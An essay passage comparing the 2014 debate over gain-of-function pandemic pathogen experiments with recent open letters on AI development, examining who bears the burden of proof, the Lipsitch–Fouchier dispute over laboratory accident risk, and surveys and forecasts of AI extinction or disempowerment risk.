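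| Pacing the Frontier | Development continues | Not stated | Not stated | No restriction yet |

Only the Cambridge statement, the pause letter and the superintelligence statement would change what people may do now. The other four leave that default in place. Scientists for Science and the open-weights signers thought it was right, while the extinction statement and Pacing the Frontier were written to make requests that people could support without agreeing on a new one.

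### The rules in the 2014 statements

The Cambridge Working Group started from a principle few scientists would reject, that the expected net benefits of any experiment should outweigh its risks. For one small class of experiments, the signers reversed the default, saying researchers should hold back until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" that included a comparison with safer ways of working.

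Under the signers' wording, the restriction would end once this assessment was done, whatever its result. Read literally, the experiments could resume even if the assessment found them too dangerous. The signers cannot have meant that, given the principle they started from, but they did not specify how favourable the result had to be or who would decide. They also wanted researchers to choose safer approaches "whenever possible", with no end date, so even after the assessment a virologist would still have had to show that a safer approach was not possible.

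*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014), published by two of the signers two months before the Cambridge meeting, predicted that an impartial assessment would find the risks of the influenza experiments unjustifiable. An opponent could fairly object that the group's organiser was asking for an assessment after he had already reached a conclusion. But the two had published their reasons, and a person who expects an assessment to support their view can still sincerely want it to be impartial. For Lipsitch, at least, "until" probably meant something close to "never" for influenza. Signers such as Casadevall and Imperiale, who opposed a moratorium, must have read it differently.

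Scientists for Science wanted work to continue because they thought risk-benefit analyses were "difficult to assess accurately". They relied on the existing system, in which peer reviewers and funding agencies examine each plan and safety committees consider how the researchers will contain the risk. They described the committees as either approving or improving these containment plans, and did not mention rejecting them. This may be only loose wording, but if the committees could not reject a plan, their review would place no burden of proof on anyone.

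Their position also contains some tension, because if nobody can weigh the risks and benefits accurately, the existing committees cannot either. The signers may have meant that experts can judge whether a particular laboratory will contain a particular virus, but cannot calculate the benefits of a whole field. This view is reasonable and fits their request for outside experts who could assess "specific experiments and existing laboratories", but it leaves nobody to weigh the benefits. The US health department's frameworks for H5N1 and H7N9 experiments already required funders to weigh them, and Lipsitch and Galvani complained that no such analysis was public, if anyone had done one.

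### The rules in the AI statements

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter sets two requirements. The first, which is permanent, is that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and the larger the possible effects, the greater this confidence must be. The letter does not specify who "we" are, though it says "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decision. The second is a pause of at least six months, whose end does not depend on finishing the shared safety rules. A company could have waited six months, resumed training without any new safety rules, and complied with the pause while breaking the permanent requirement.

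The shared safety rules were supposed to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a criminal trial, the prosecution must meet that standard. The drafters applied it to the developer, who may not build the system if any reasonable doubt remains. In a footnote they claimed ample legal precedent for this, but their example does not support it. The OECD's AI principles require only that systems do not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Cars meet the OECD standard, but nobody could prove them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

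"Pause Giant AI Experiments" makes a better argument by quoting OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replying that the point had arrived. OpenAI had thus already accepted that a developer might one day have to satisfy an outside reviewer, and the two sides disagreed about when.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement assigns no burden of proof. It calls the risk a global priority, which is a claim about how much attention the risk deserves, and a government could act on it by funding research, licensing developers or banning some models. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war implies that action need not wait for proof, since governments prepare for both without proof that one is coming. That is a good reason to spend money on an unproven risk, but it does not settle whether a developer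 should need permission.

The superintelligence statement is much more definite. Its signers want a prohibition that governments do not lift before there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Both conditions are necessary for lifting the ban, but governments could keep it even after both were met. The word "will" makes the scientific condition harder to meet than "can" would, because scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that the companies and countries building superintelligence would use it.

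Nobody has set a threshold for either condition. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that in the organisers' polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. If those figures are roughly right, building superintelligence does not currently have strong public support. But the poll comes from the campaign itself, and it does not show how much support would be enough to lift a ban.

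The signers asked for public consent as well as proof, and consent is not really a matter of evidence. Under this statement, public refusal would be enough to block a technology that every expert thought safe. Hardin, writing for the institute, likewise complained that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

Pacing the Frontier says only that society "may need the option to buy time". It does not specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown or who would assess it. Its request still bears on the burden of proof, because evidence is of little use to a government that cannot act on it.

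At the other extreme, the open-weights letter from Nvidia and other companies puts the burden on anyone who wants a restriction. It opposes "premature restrictions" and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The signers had some reason to expect new rules. AsiaOne (2026) reported that US lawmakers, alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, had proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" in AI models, and that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over alleged technology theft. An outright ban on open weights was a less obvious threat, since even Anthropic was not calling for one.

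Their standard of evidence fits badly with their admission that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when a manufacturer can recall a faulty product, but by the time an open-weight model's harm is demonstrated, it may be too late to withdraw the model. The signers could answer that damage from a weaker model would warn governments before anyone released a stronger one. This would work if harms grow gradually from one model to the next, but not if a single release could cause a catastrophe with little warning.

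### The Nuremberg argument and the people outside the laboratory

The main ethical argument for putting the burden of proof on pathogen researchers comes from the Nuremberg Code, rules for human experiments that judges drew up in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors. Lipsitch and Galvani relied on its requirements that an experiment produce results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods", and that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment addresses.

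The judges wrote these rules to protect the subjects of experiments. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that they apply with even more force to research that puts the public at risk. Volunteers have agreed to take part, and researchers know who they are and can monitor them, but someone who catches an escaped virus from a stranger never consented. If researchers owe volunteers proof that an experiment is necessary and its risks proportionate, it is hard to see why they should owe the public less.

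Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson developed this argument in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (2015) and explained why existing reviews had missed the problem. Research ethics had concentrated on human subjects, and an experiment on a virus may have none. Biosafety specialists had treated accidental infections largely as a matter of laboratory workers' health. Neither group was looking after the public, who would suffer most from an outbreak. The three wanted the Code's requirements of usefulness, necessity and proportion to cover any research that threatens public health, even if it has no human subjects.

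The Cambridge signers could not apply the whole of *The Nuremberg Code*. Its first rule requires the subject's informed consent and makes everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment personally responsible for the quality of that consent. No virologist could get consent from everyone a pandemic might reach. Applied literally, the rule would forbid all research with any risk to outsiders, including ordinary work on existing pathogens, which the signers did not oppose.

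The usual substitute for individual consent is public involvement. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid, who wrote *Gain-of-Function Research* for the NIH, found broad agreement in the literature that decisions about these experiments needed wider consultation and more openness. He cited Duprex, who helped write the Scientists for Science statement, and Lipsitch among those calling for this. Consulting the public falls well short of asking each person at risk, so the analogy with clinical trials is imperfect. But if the people at risk cannot consent, the researchers need stronger reasons for imposing that risk.

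The requirement to rule out safer methods has the greatest practical effect, and its wording matters a great deal. Under the US frameworks of 2013, the government could fund an experiment of this kind only if no feasible, less risky method could address "the same scientific question". A researcher can pass that test by asking a narrow question. If the question is whether a particular virus could become transmissible among mammals, making such a virus may be the only direct way to find out. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted researchers to show instead that no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. That test compares the experiment with vaccine research, drug development and everything else that protects people from influenza.

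Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, made a similar criticism of a later US funding framework. He argued that the framework's principle on alternatives failed to recognise that different experiments can promote the same values. Government policy therefore still had much the same weakness after years of debate.

Lipsitch and Galvani suggested alternatives including computer modelling, experiments on parts of a virus, and the development of vaccines that would work against many strains. They thought these would be safer, usually cheaper, and more useful. The alternatives might therefore supply most of the practical benefit, though Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that scientists will eventually need whole viruses to understand fully how influenza spreads among people.

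They also doubted that the contested experiments would help as much as their defenders claimed. A list of worrying mutations is useful only if health agencies find those mutations in time, but most bird flu sequences from the preceding five years were more than eight months old when they reached the main public database. Even strong warnings did not guarantee action, as most live bird markets in China stayed open after H7N9 began infecting people. These are good arguments about the benefits available in 2014, but they depend on slow surveillance and weak public health responses, both of which could improve.

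The paper also makes a point about funding. Most grant proposals that could advance science are never funded, because budgets are limited and agencies prefer something more promising, safer or more humane. Applicants for public money therefore already carry a burden of proof, and by default the experiment does not take place. Requiring a fuller justification for the most dangerous proposals extends this existing rule and doesn't take away a freedom that researchers had, at least where they depend on grants.

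### Uncertain benefits, costly delays and the objection to precaution

Selgelid accepted many of the same considerations but did not want to make them conditions that a study must meet. He proposed judging each study on eight scales, including the importance of the question, the balance of risk and benefit, and whether the risks fall on people unlikely to gain. Serious doubt about whether safer research would do as well counts against a study in his framework, but other merits can make up for it. This is more realistic than a simple pass or fail, because researchers can rarely prove that no alternative exists. But a scale does not specify where a funding agency should stop, or what it should do about a study that nobody yet knows how to place on it, so the agency would still need a default.

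Scientists for Science raised a different objection when they wrote that results are often unanticipated. A researcher who must prove the benefit in advance cannot count discoveries that nobody foresaw, so a strict burden of proof will block some valuable work. But safer experiments are equally likely to produce surprises, so unpredictability is a reason to support a wide range of research and is not a special reason to support the dangerous part. A task force report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists followed the World Health Organization in holding that researchers must use the less risky method when it would be equally beneficial. It recommended comparing studies with each other, because considering only whether to do a particular study leaves out what else the time and money could achieve.

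Delaying research can also lead to deaths. Influenza viruses evolve whether or not anyone studies them, and a natural pandemic could arrive while a committee is still assessing research that might have helped. Precautions can be unfair, too. According to Selgelid's summary, Ian Lipkin, the virologist on both 2014 lists, argued that requiring the highest level of containment could exclude scientists in poorer countries.

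COVID-19 did not settle the gain-of-function debate. *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2020) argues that the pandemic validated some of each camp's arguments and called others into question. The pandemic showed how vulnerable societies are to a new pathogen, which makes preparation more valuable and a laboratory accident more frightening.

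The harm a delay does depends on how much research it stops. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of scientists with varied opinions. The participants found that research on infectious agents is necessary for treatment and prevention, and that the experiments of concern are a very small fraction of biological research. A heavier burden of proof on that fraction would leave nearly all of the necessary work untouched. The fraction could still contain something important, but its defenders would then have to identify it, as the Cambridge signers were asking them to do.

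Some experiments might meet the burden. In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), Lipsitch accepted that work on highly dangerous strains is justifiable in narrow circumstances, such as learning how a virus already "infecting millions of people daily" escapes the immune system. An accident with such a virus would probably add less danger than the release of a new one, and the findings could be useful immediately.

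The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection to such rules. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The principle has weak and strong forms. In the weak form, used in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, takes the strong form and puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of the activity". Sunstein noted in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a short version of his argument, that the strong form also applies to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

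Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every choice carries some risk, including the choice to do nothing. Banning an experiment, for example, risks deaths that its findings would have prevented. Regulators who must avoid every step that might cause harm can therefore neither allow the experiment nor forbid it. He thought people fail to notice this because they concentrate on one danger at a time, feel losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and overrate dangers that come easily to mind. The last tendency may have affected how people judged the dangers in both disputes, since recent security lapses gave the campaigners much of their audience.

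The objection is correct about rules that demand proof of harmlessness, but the Cambridge signers did not propose such a rule. They asked for a comparison of risks and benefits, including alternatives, which is close to the wider view that Sunstein recommended. He also accepted that a low probability of disaster can justify regulation, as it can justify buying insurance. The objection applies much more strongly to the pause letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and to a prohibition on superintelligence if its supporters count the disasters superintelligence might cause and ignore the diseases it might cure.

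Comparing risks and benefits takes time, however, and researchers need a default until the comparison is finished. The best argument for waiting is that if the experiments turn out to be safe, a year's delay usually means getting the same knowledge a year later, whereas nobody can undo the escape of a new virus. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay is likely to be disastrous or the chance of an escape is extremely small. Scientists for Science trusted their containment and believed that chance was small, so much of the disagreement about the default was about the size of the risk.

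### Applying the reasoning to AI

Campaigners for AI restraint also argue that safer alternatives exist. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for developers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Hardin argued that AI tools could help solve the most pressing problems without superintelligence.

Whether they are right depends partly on how the question is phrased, as it did for the virologists. If the aim is a more capable general-purpose model, nothing can replace training one. If the aim is to treat a disease or improve a public service, specialised tools and existing models can compete, and a developer would have to explain why they are inadequate. The second question seems fairer, because the public is supposed to benefit from what a model does, not from its existence. But Lipsitch and Galvani could name particular research programmes and compare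 their prospects with those of the disputed experiments, whereas the AI statements only assert that tools would be enough.

The argument is weakest for defence. The open-weights signers wrote that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to those of the attackers. An older, safer model is no substitute if the attacker has a newer one. An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some support for the demand for open models. According to AsiaOne, the company said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-source model because closed models come with restrictions on cybersecurity work. This is limited evidence, since it is a single case reported by a company that signed the letter. Giving trusted defenders wider access to closed models might also have solved the problem.

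A larger difference is how much one laboratory can achieve by holding back. The risk of an accident roughly adds up across laboratories, so if ten run equally dangerous experiments and one stops, the risk falls by about a tenth, whatever the other nine do. A government can therefore reduce the risk by imposing a burden of proof on the laboratories it funds, even if foreign laboratories continue. It may reduce the risk further by discouraging imitation, which several critics worried would spread such work to places with weaker safeguards.

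Some AI dangers add up in the same way, since a company that does not build a model cannot lose control of it or have criminals misuse it. The danger of a race is different because, if several companies are close to building a system that nobody can control, one company's withdrawal may only change which of them builds it first. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on Pacing the Frontier, compared the prospect of AI systems building better ones to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

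One company's restraint could still help, by delaying frontier development if that company leads or by making an agreement easier, but it is much less reliable than one virologist's restraint. This explains why the pause letter called for a "public and verifiable" halt by all key actors, with a government moratorium if they did not act quickly. A burden of proof that binds only the most careful developer could even make matters worse by letting a careless one take the lead. To work against a race, the rule has to apply to every serious competitor, which for AI means applying it in several countries.

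Both sides in 2014 wanted experts to judge the proof, but they wanted different kinds of experts. Lipsitch and Galvani did not want people with an interest in performing or funding the research to dominate the assessment, whereas Scientists for Science wanted assessors with the technical skill to judge particular laboratories. Skilled and disinterested judges are hard to find because the people who know most about a narrow field usually work in it. This is harder still in AI, where much of the expertise and most of the detailed knowledge of frontier models is inside the companies that sell them.

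Even a skilled, independent judge might be unable to reach a verdict. If the pause letter was right that even the creators of frontier models could not understand them, no auditor in 2023 could have certified a new model as safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and six months of work on safety rules was unlikely to change that. The letter's standard would then either prolong the pause indefinitely or have to give way to something weaker. The superintelligence statement sets no fixed date but makes a whole scientific field the judge. It has no procedure for deciding when agreement is broad enough or whose opinion counts.

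A staged rule would be more workable. The pause letter hinted at one by saying that confidence should grow with a system's possible effects. Developers could test each model before training a more powerful one, and an outside body could demand better evidence at each step. The virologists' critics had no equivalent, because they feared the creation of the virus itself. But new abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, so tests on one model are an uncertain guide to the next.

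Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out, so they can help someone who has to prove danger more than someone who has to prove safety. Dawn Song of Meta, another signer of Pacing the Frontier, wrote that her evaluations show frontier AI agents can now discover and exploit weaknesses in real software. A successful test proves that the ability exists, but a failed one may mean only that the testers did not ask in the right way. Song's results still might not satisfy the open-weights signers, who asked for demonstrated harms and did not specify whether a demonstrated ability to cause harm would count.

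## Attempts to put numbers on the risk

The Cambridge signers had demanded a quantitative assessment, and their organiser, Marc Lipsitch, soon attempted one. In December 2014, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated how many deaths to expect from a year of work at one laboratory on a transmissible, virulent flu virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an example of the method and wanted others to challenge the figures. Ron Fouchier did so six weeks later, using the same method and some of the same records, but his estimate of the chance of an outbreak was about 40 million times lower.

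### The 2014 estimate, step by step

Lipsitch and Inglesby defined risk the way insurers do, as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. To calculate it, they needed to know how often laboratory workers become infected, how often such an infection would start a pandemic, and how many people the pandemic would kill.

For the first input they used US records on "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins regulated by the government. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years of operation, which gives a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They called this a minimum because the 2,044 also included laboratories at other safety levels. A second set of records, from a US government institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent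 per full-time worker per year.

The second input came from epidemic models. One simulation had given a 10 to 20 percent chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would set off an uncontrollable outbreak. Simpler models gave 5 to 60 percent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used this wider range. They multiplied it by the infection rate to get a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

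For the third input, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's seven billion people, as earlier flu pandemics had. They put the share of infected people who would die at 1 percent for a much weakened virus and 60 percent for one as lethal as H5N1 appeared to be. Because of an arithmetic error, the published article gave the death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected it to between 20 million and 1.6 billion.

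After the correction, multiplying the three inputs gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. These figures are averages over many hypothetical years, almost all with no deaths and a very few with millions.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that the estimate could be too high because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra protection, and because a virus that spreads among laboratory animals may not spread among people. They added that it could also be too low, since other countries may have weaker safety standards than the United States.

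### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that historical averages ignored the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam. Workers there handled infected ferrets in airtight cabinets with built-in gloves. The workers were vaccinated against the virus they studied, and anyone exposed to it would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

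He began with the same federal records but counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents over seven years, or 70,000 person-years in total. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses below 1 per 70,000 person-years. He then divided by ten for the cabinets, training and other precautions, and reduced the result further for vaccination and drugs, to reach 1 infection in 10 million person-years. Ten people could enter his laboratory, so it should have fewer than one infection in a million years.

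Fouchier then lowered the estimated chance that an infected worker would pass on the virus from 5–60 percent to at most 0.003 percent. On these figures, a worker's infection would spread to someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is about five billion years old.

The table below breaks the gap between the two estimates into factors, calculated from the two papers' figures after converting them to laboratory-years.

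| Fouchier's change | Factor by which the estimate falls | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses | 4 | No viral infections in the records, treated as fewer than one |
| Ten people with access instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 3 | 65 percent effectiveness against ordinary flu |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | 80 percent effectiveness |
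| Infected worker sheds less virus | 100 | Assumption, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts in five days, cut to one or none |
| Virus spreads less well among people | 2 | Assumption from ferret experiments |

The first five changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. Fouchier also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, but he offered no other figure, so the lethality of the virus accounts for none of the gap.

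### Which inputs hold up

Fouchier was right that an average over all regulated microbes is a poor guide to one unusually careful flu laboratory, but many of his reductions are hard to defend. *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) called the factor of ten for safety equipment and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Fouchier had admitted that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions worked, though he considered his figures conservative. Without those two factors, the gap shrinks from 40 million to 40,000.

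The absence of viral infections from the records is also weaker evidence than he supposed. If an event has not occurred in n laboratory-years, then by a standard statistical rule its rate could be as high as 3/n. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the infection rate could have been as high as about 0.15 percent, not far below the original 0.2 percent. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that many infections probably go unreported.

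They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice. Many workers in the federal records had been vaccinated or were treated promptly, so the 0.2 percent already partly reflects those measures. They thought drugs and a vaccine together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their best argument against Fouchier's estimate concerned accidents that nobody notices. Fouchier multiplied the risk reductions from his safeguards as if they were independent, but quarantine and prompt treatment both depend on staff noticing an exposure. If staff miss one exposure in ten, quarantine cannot reduce the overall risk by much more than a factor of ten, however strictly it is enforced. In the CDC's recent accidents with anthrax, bird flu and Ebola, staff had sent material out of high containment without realising how dangerous it was, and the first laboratory's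 airtight cabinets could not protect people in the laboratory that received it.

Fouchier's claim that his viruses had adapted to ferrets, not people, also weakened his case for the experiments, which were supposed to help health agencies recognise wild viruses that threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that if only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by a factor of four, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would concern the wrong viruses. Fouchier had already argued that animal models still teach researchers about basic biology, provided they check the results before applying them to people. That is reasonable, but it defends the experiments more as basic science than as an early warning system.

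Whether the research is justified depends heavily on the probability that it starts a pandemic. In a simplified example, a pandemic would kill 10 million people. If the chance of starting one is 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the expected toll is one death per thousand years of work. Research that saved 50 lives a year would be indefensible at the first probability and clearly worthwhile at the second, so two people with the same ethics could disagree about it because they estimated the probability differently.

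Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, tried to show that the research was too dangerous even on Fouchier's figures. He applied Fouchier's rate of one infection in a million laboratory-years to 30 laboratories working for ten years, which gives a 0.03 percent chance of at least one infection. Assuming a 10 percent chance that an infection would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, he calculated 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He wrote that no review board would approve a study on human subjects with 14 potential deaths a year.

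Klotz's estimate of 4,200 deaths is less damaging than it looks, because it uses Fouchier's infection rate but not his much lower chance of spread. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread, Klotz's formula gives about one death. However, Klotz usefully pointed out that a regulator has to consider the whole field. Fouchier calculated the risk from one exceptionally careful laboratory, and nobody could assume that 30 laboratories would all match it.

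The number of laboratories also affects Fouchier's comparison with nature. He argued that natural flu pandemics, which had occurred about every 30 years, were far more likely than pandemics started by a laboratory. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate, 30 laboratories would together start pandemics about as often as they occur naturally.

### "Over twice a week"

The Cambridge Working Group's statement had raised alarm with a different number. It claimed that incidents with regulated pathogens had been accelerating and were occurring "on average over twice a week" in US academic and government laboratories. Racaniello reportedly disputed this claim on his podcast.

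Two incidents a week is more than 100 a year, but the federal records that Fouchier cited show only 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, across laboratories at all safety levels. Both figures could be correct, because the records come from a system for reporting thefts, losses and releases, most of which infect nobody. If the twice-weekly rate had held for all seven years, there would have been roughly one infection for every 65 incidents.

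The Cambridge figure was therefore a poor measure of danger. It came just after a mention of smallpox and anthrax, so readers could easily imagine two near-disasters a week. The claim that incidents were accelerating is also ambiguous, since reports may increase because laboratories have become more careless or more honest.

Counting only infections leaves out important failures. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that the CDC had reported several potentially serious exposures in 2014, none of which would have counted as infections in their calculation. The Cambridge statement gave only the number of incidents, which is better evidence of how often procedures fail but less useful than the number of infections for estimating deaths.

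### The Gryphon assessment

As part of the policy review that followed the funding pause, the NIH commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific (NSABB, 2016). *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the eight-month study, which Casagrande led. The study covered modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses and had three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. For the first part, Casagrande had planned to model in detail the events that could lead to an outbreak, including natural disasters.

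Gryphon compared the risk of research on modified viruses with the risk of research on the natural strains, rather than simply repeating Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation. This avoids much of the argument about accident rates. If the same people do both kinds of research in the same building, their error rate affects both risks and largely cancels out, leaving the difference between the viruses.

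A ratio alone, however, does not show whether the research is acceptable. An experiment that makes a risk ten times greater may still be safe if the original risk was one in a billion, but not if it was one in a thousand. The ratio also depends on which natural strain is used for comparison. In a later talk, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Almost any new strain would look less alarming beside that virus than beside an ordinary seasonal one.

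The Cambridge signers had wanted a single quantitative assessment of risks and benefits. The three parts of Gryphon's assessment each used a different method, so nobody could simply subtract the expected deaths from the expected lives saved. Officials still had to judge how much a gain in knowledge was worth.

Critics also had little time to check the work. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and limited himself to the chapter on accidents. The NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) shows that the board asked speakers in January 2016 whether the assumptions were sound and whether any risks or benefits were overstated or understated. These were the right questions, but a month that included Christmas was too short for outsiders to answer them properly.

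### Surveys of AI researchers

Lipsitch and Inglesby could start from a record of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. AI has no similar record, and the systems change so quickly that a year of operation in 2023 is hardly comparable to one in 2026. Numerical estimates of AI risk therefore have to rely on expert opinion.

The best-known attempts are the surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one question, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and it covers more than extinction, since people could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

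*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions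 in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far. The small change in the mean suggests that researchers' views moved less than the doubled median implies.

Opinions varied widely. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave them at least a 25 percent chance. Nine in ten people invited did not respond, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did. The organisers also thought researchers at frontier AI companies were underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find people to invite.

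Self-selection can have a large effect on risk estimates. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who sign an open letter are even more strongly self-selected.

The answers also depend on how organisers phrase a question. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked about the year machines could take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in the 2023 round. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, the 10 percent figure for extinction or disempowerment is also unlikely to be precise.

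Belief in serious risk also does not imply support for a pause. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent of the same researchers chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of that summer, but the two surveys asked different questions, so they do not measure the change.

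### Forecasters and single numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting ("superforecasters") and the public for specific predictions, then measures their accuracy over time. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked its panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. The article itself concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are disturbingly high.

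Tracking accuracy helps by showing which forecasters deserve more trust on questions that are answered soon. It helps less with catastrophe, because someone who correctly predicts next year's AI models may still have no special insight into human extinction.

Estimates from other forecasters differ widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two. Nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. A study with 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz took the spread to mean that "we are clueless", though she thought the second figure was probably closer to the truth.

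Part of the spread comes from different definitions, as the following estimates show.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10 percent |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 | Death of most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5 percent |
| Superforecasters and other experts | Extinction caused by AI | End of the century | 0.38 percent |
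| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Death of all humans | Within ten years | More than 10 percent |
| 272 experts, MIT study, 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks |

The MIT result, reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, sounds the most alarming, but its threshold of $100 billion in losses is much lower than extinction. Estimates can also change when others repeat them. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, gave his estimate for the next ten years. The Irish Times presented it as a forecast for 2030, which would make the yearly risk more than twice as high.

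The 10 percent figure now appears so often that its repetition can look like confirmation. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, as Harford noted in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). AI models repeat the figure too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing that includes these estimates, so their agreement should not make anyone more confident in the figure.

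*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, objects to governments using any of these figures. It argues that the figures come from no validated model or method, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a guess it cannot justify to them. The bird flu dispute partly supports this objection, because two informed estimates differed by a factor of 40 million although both started from accident records.

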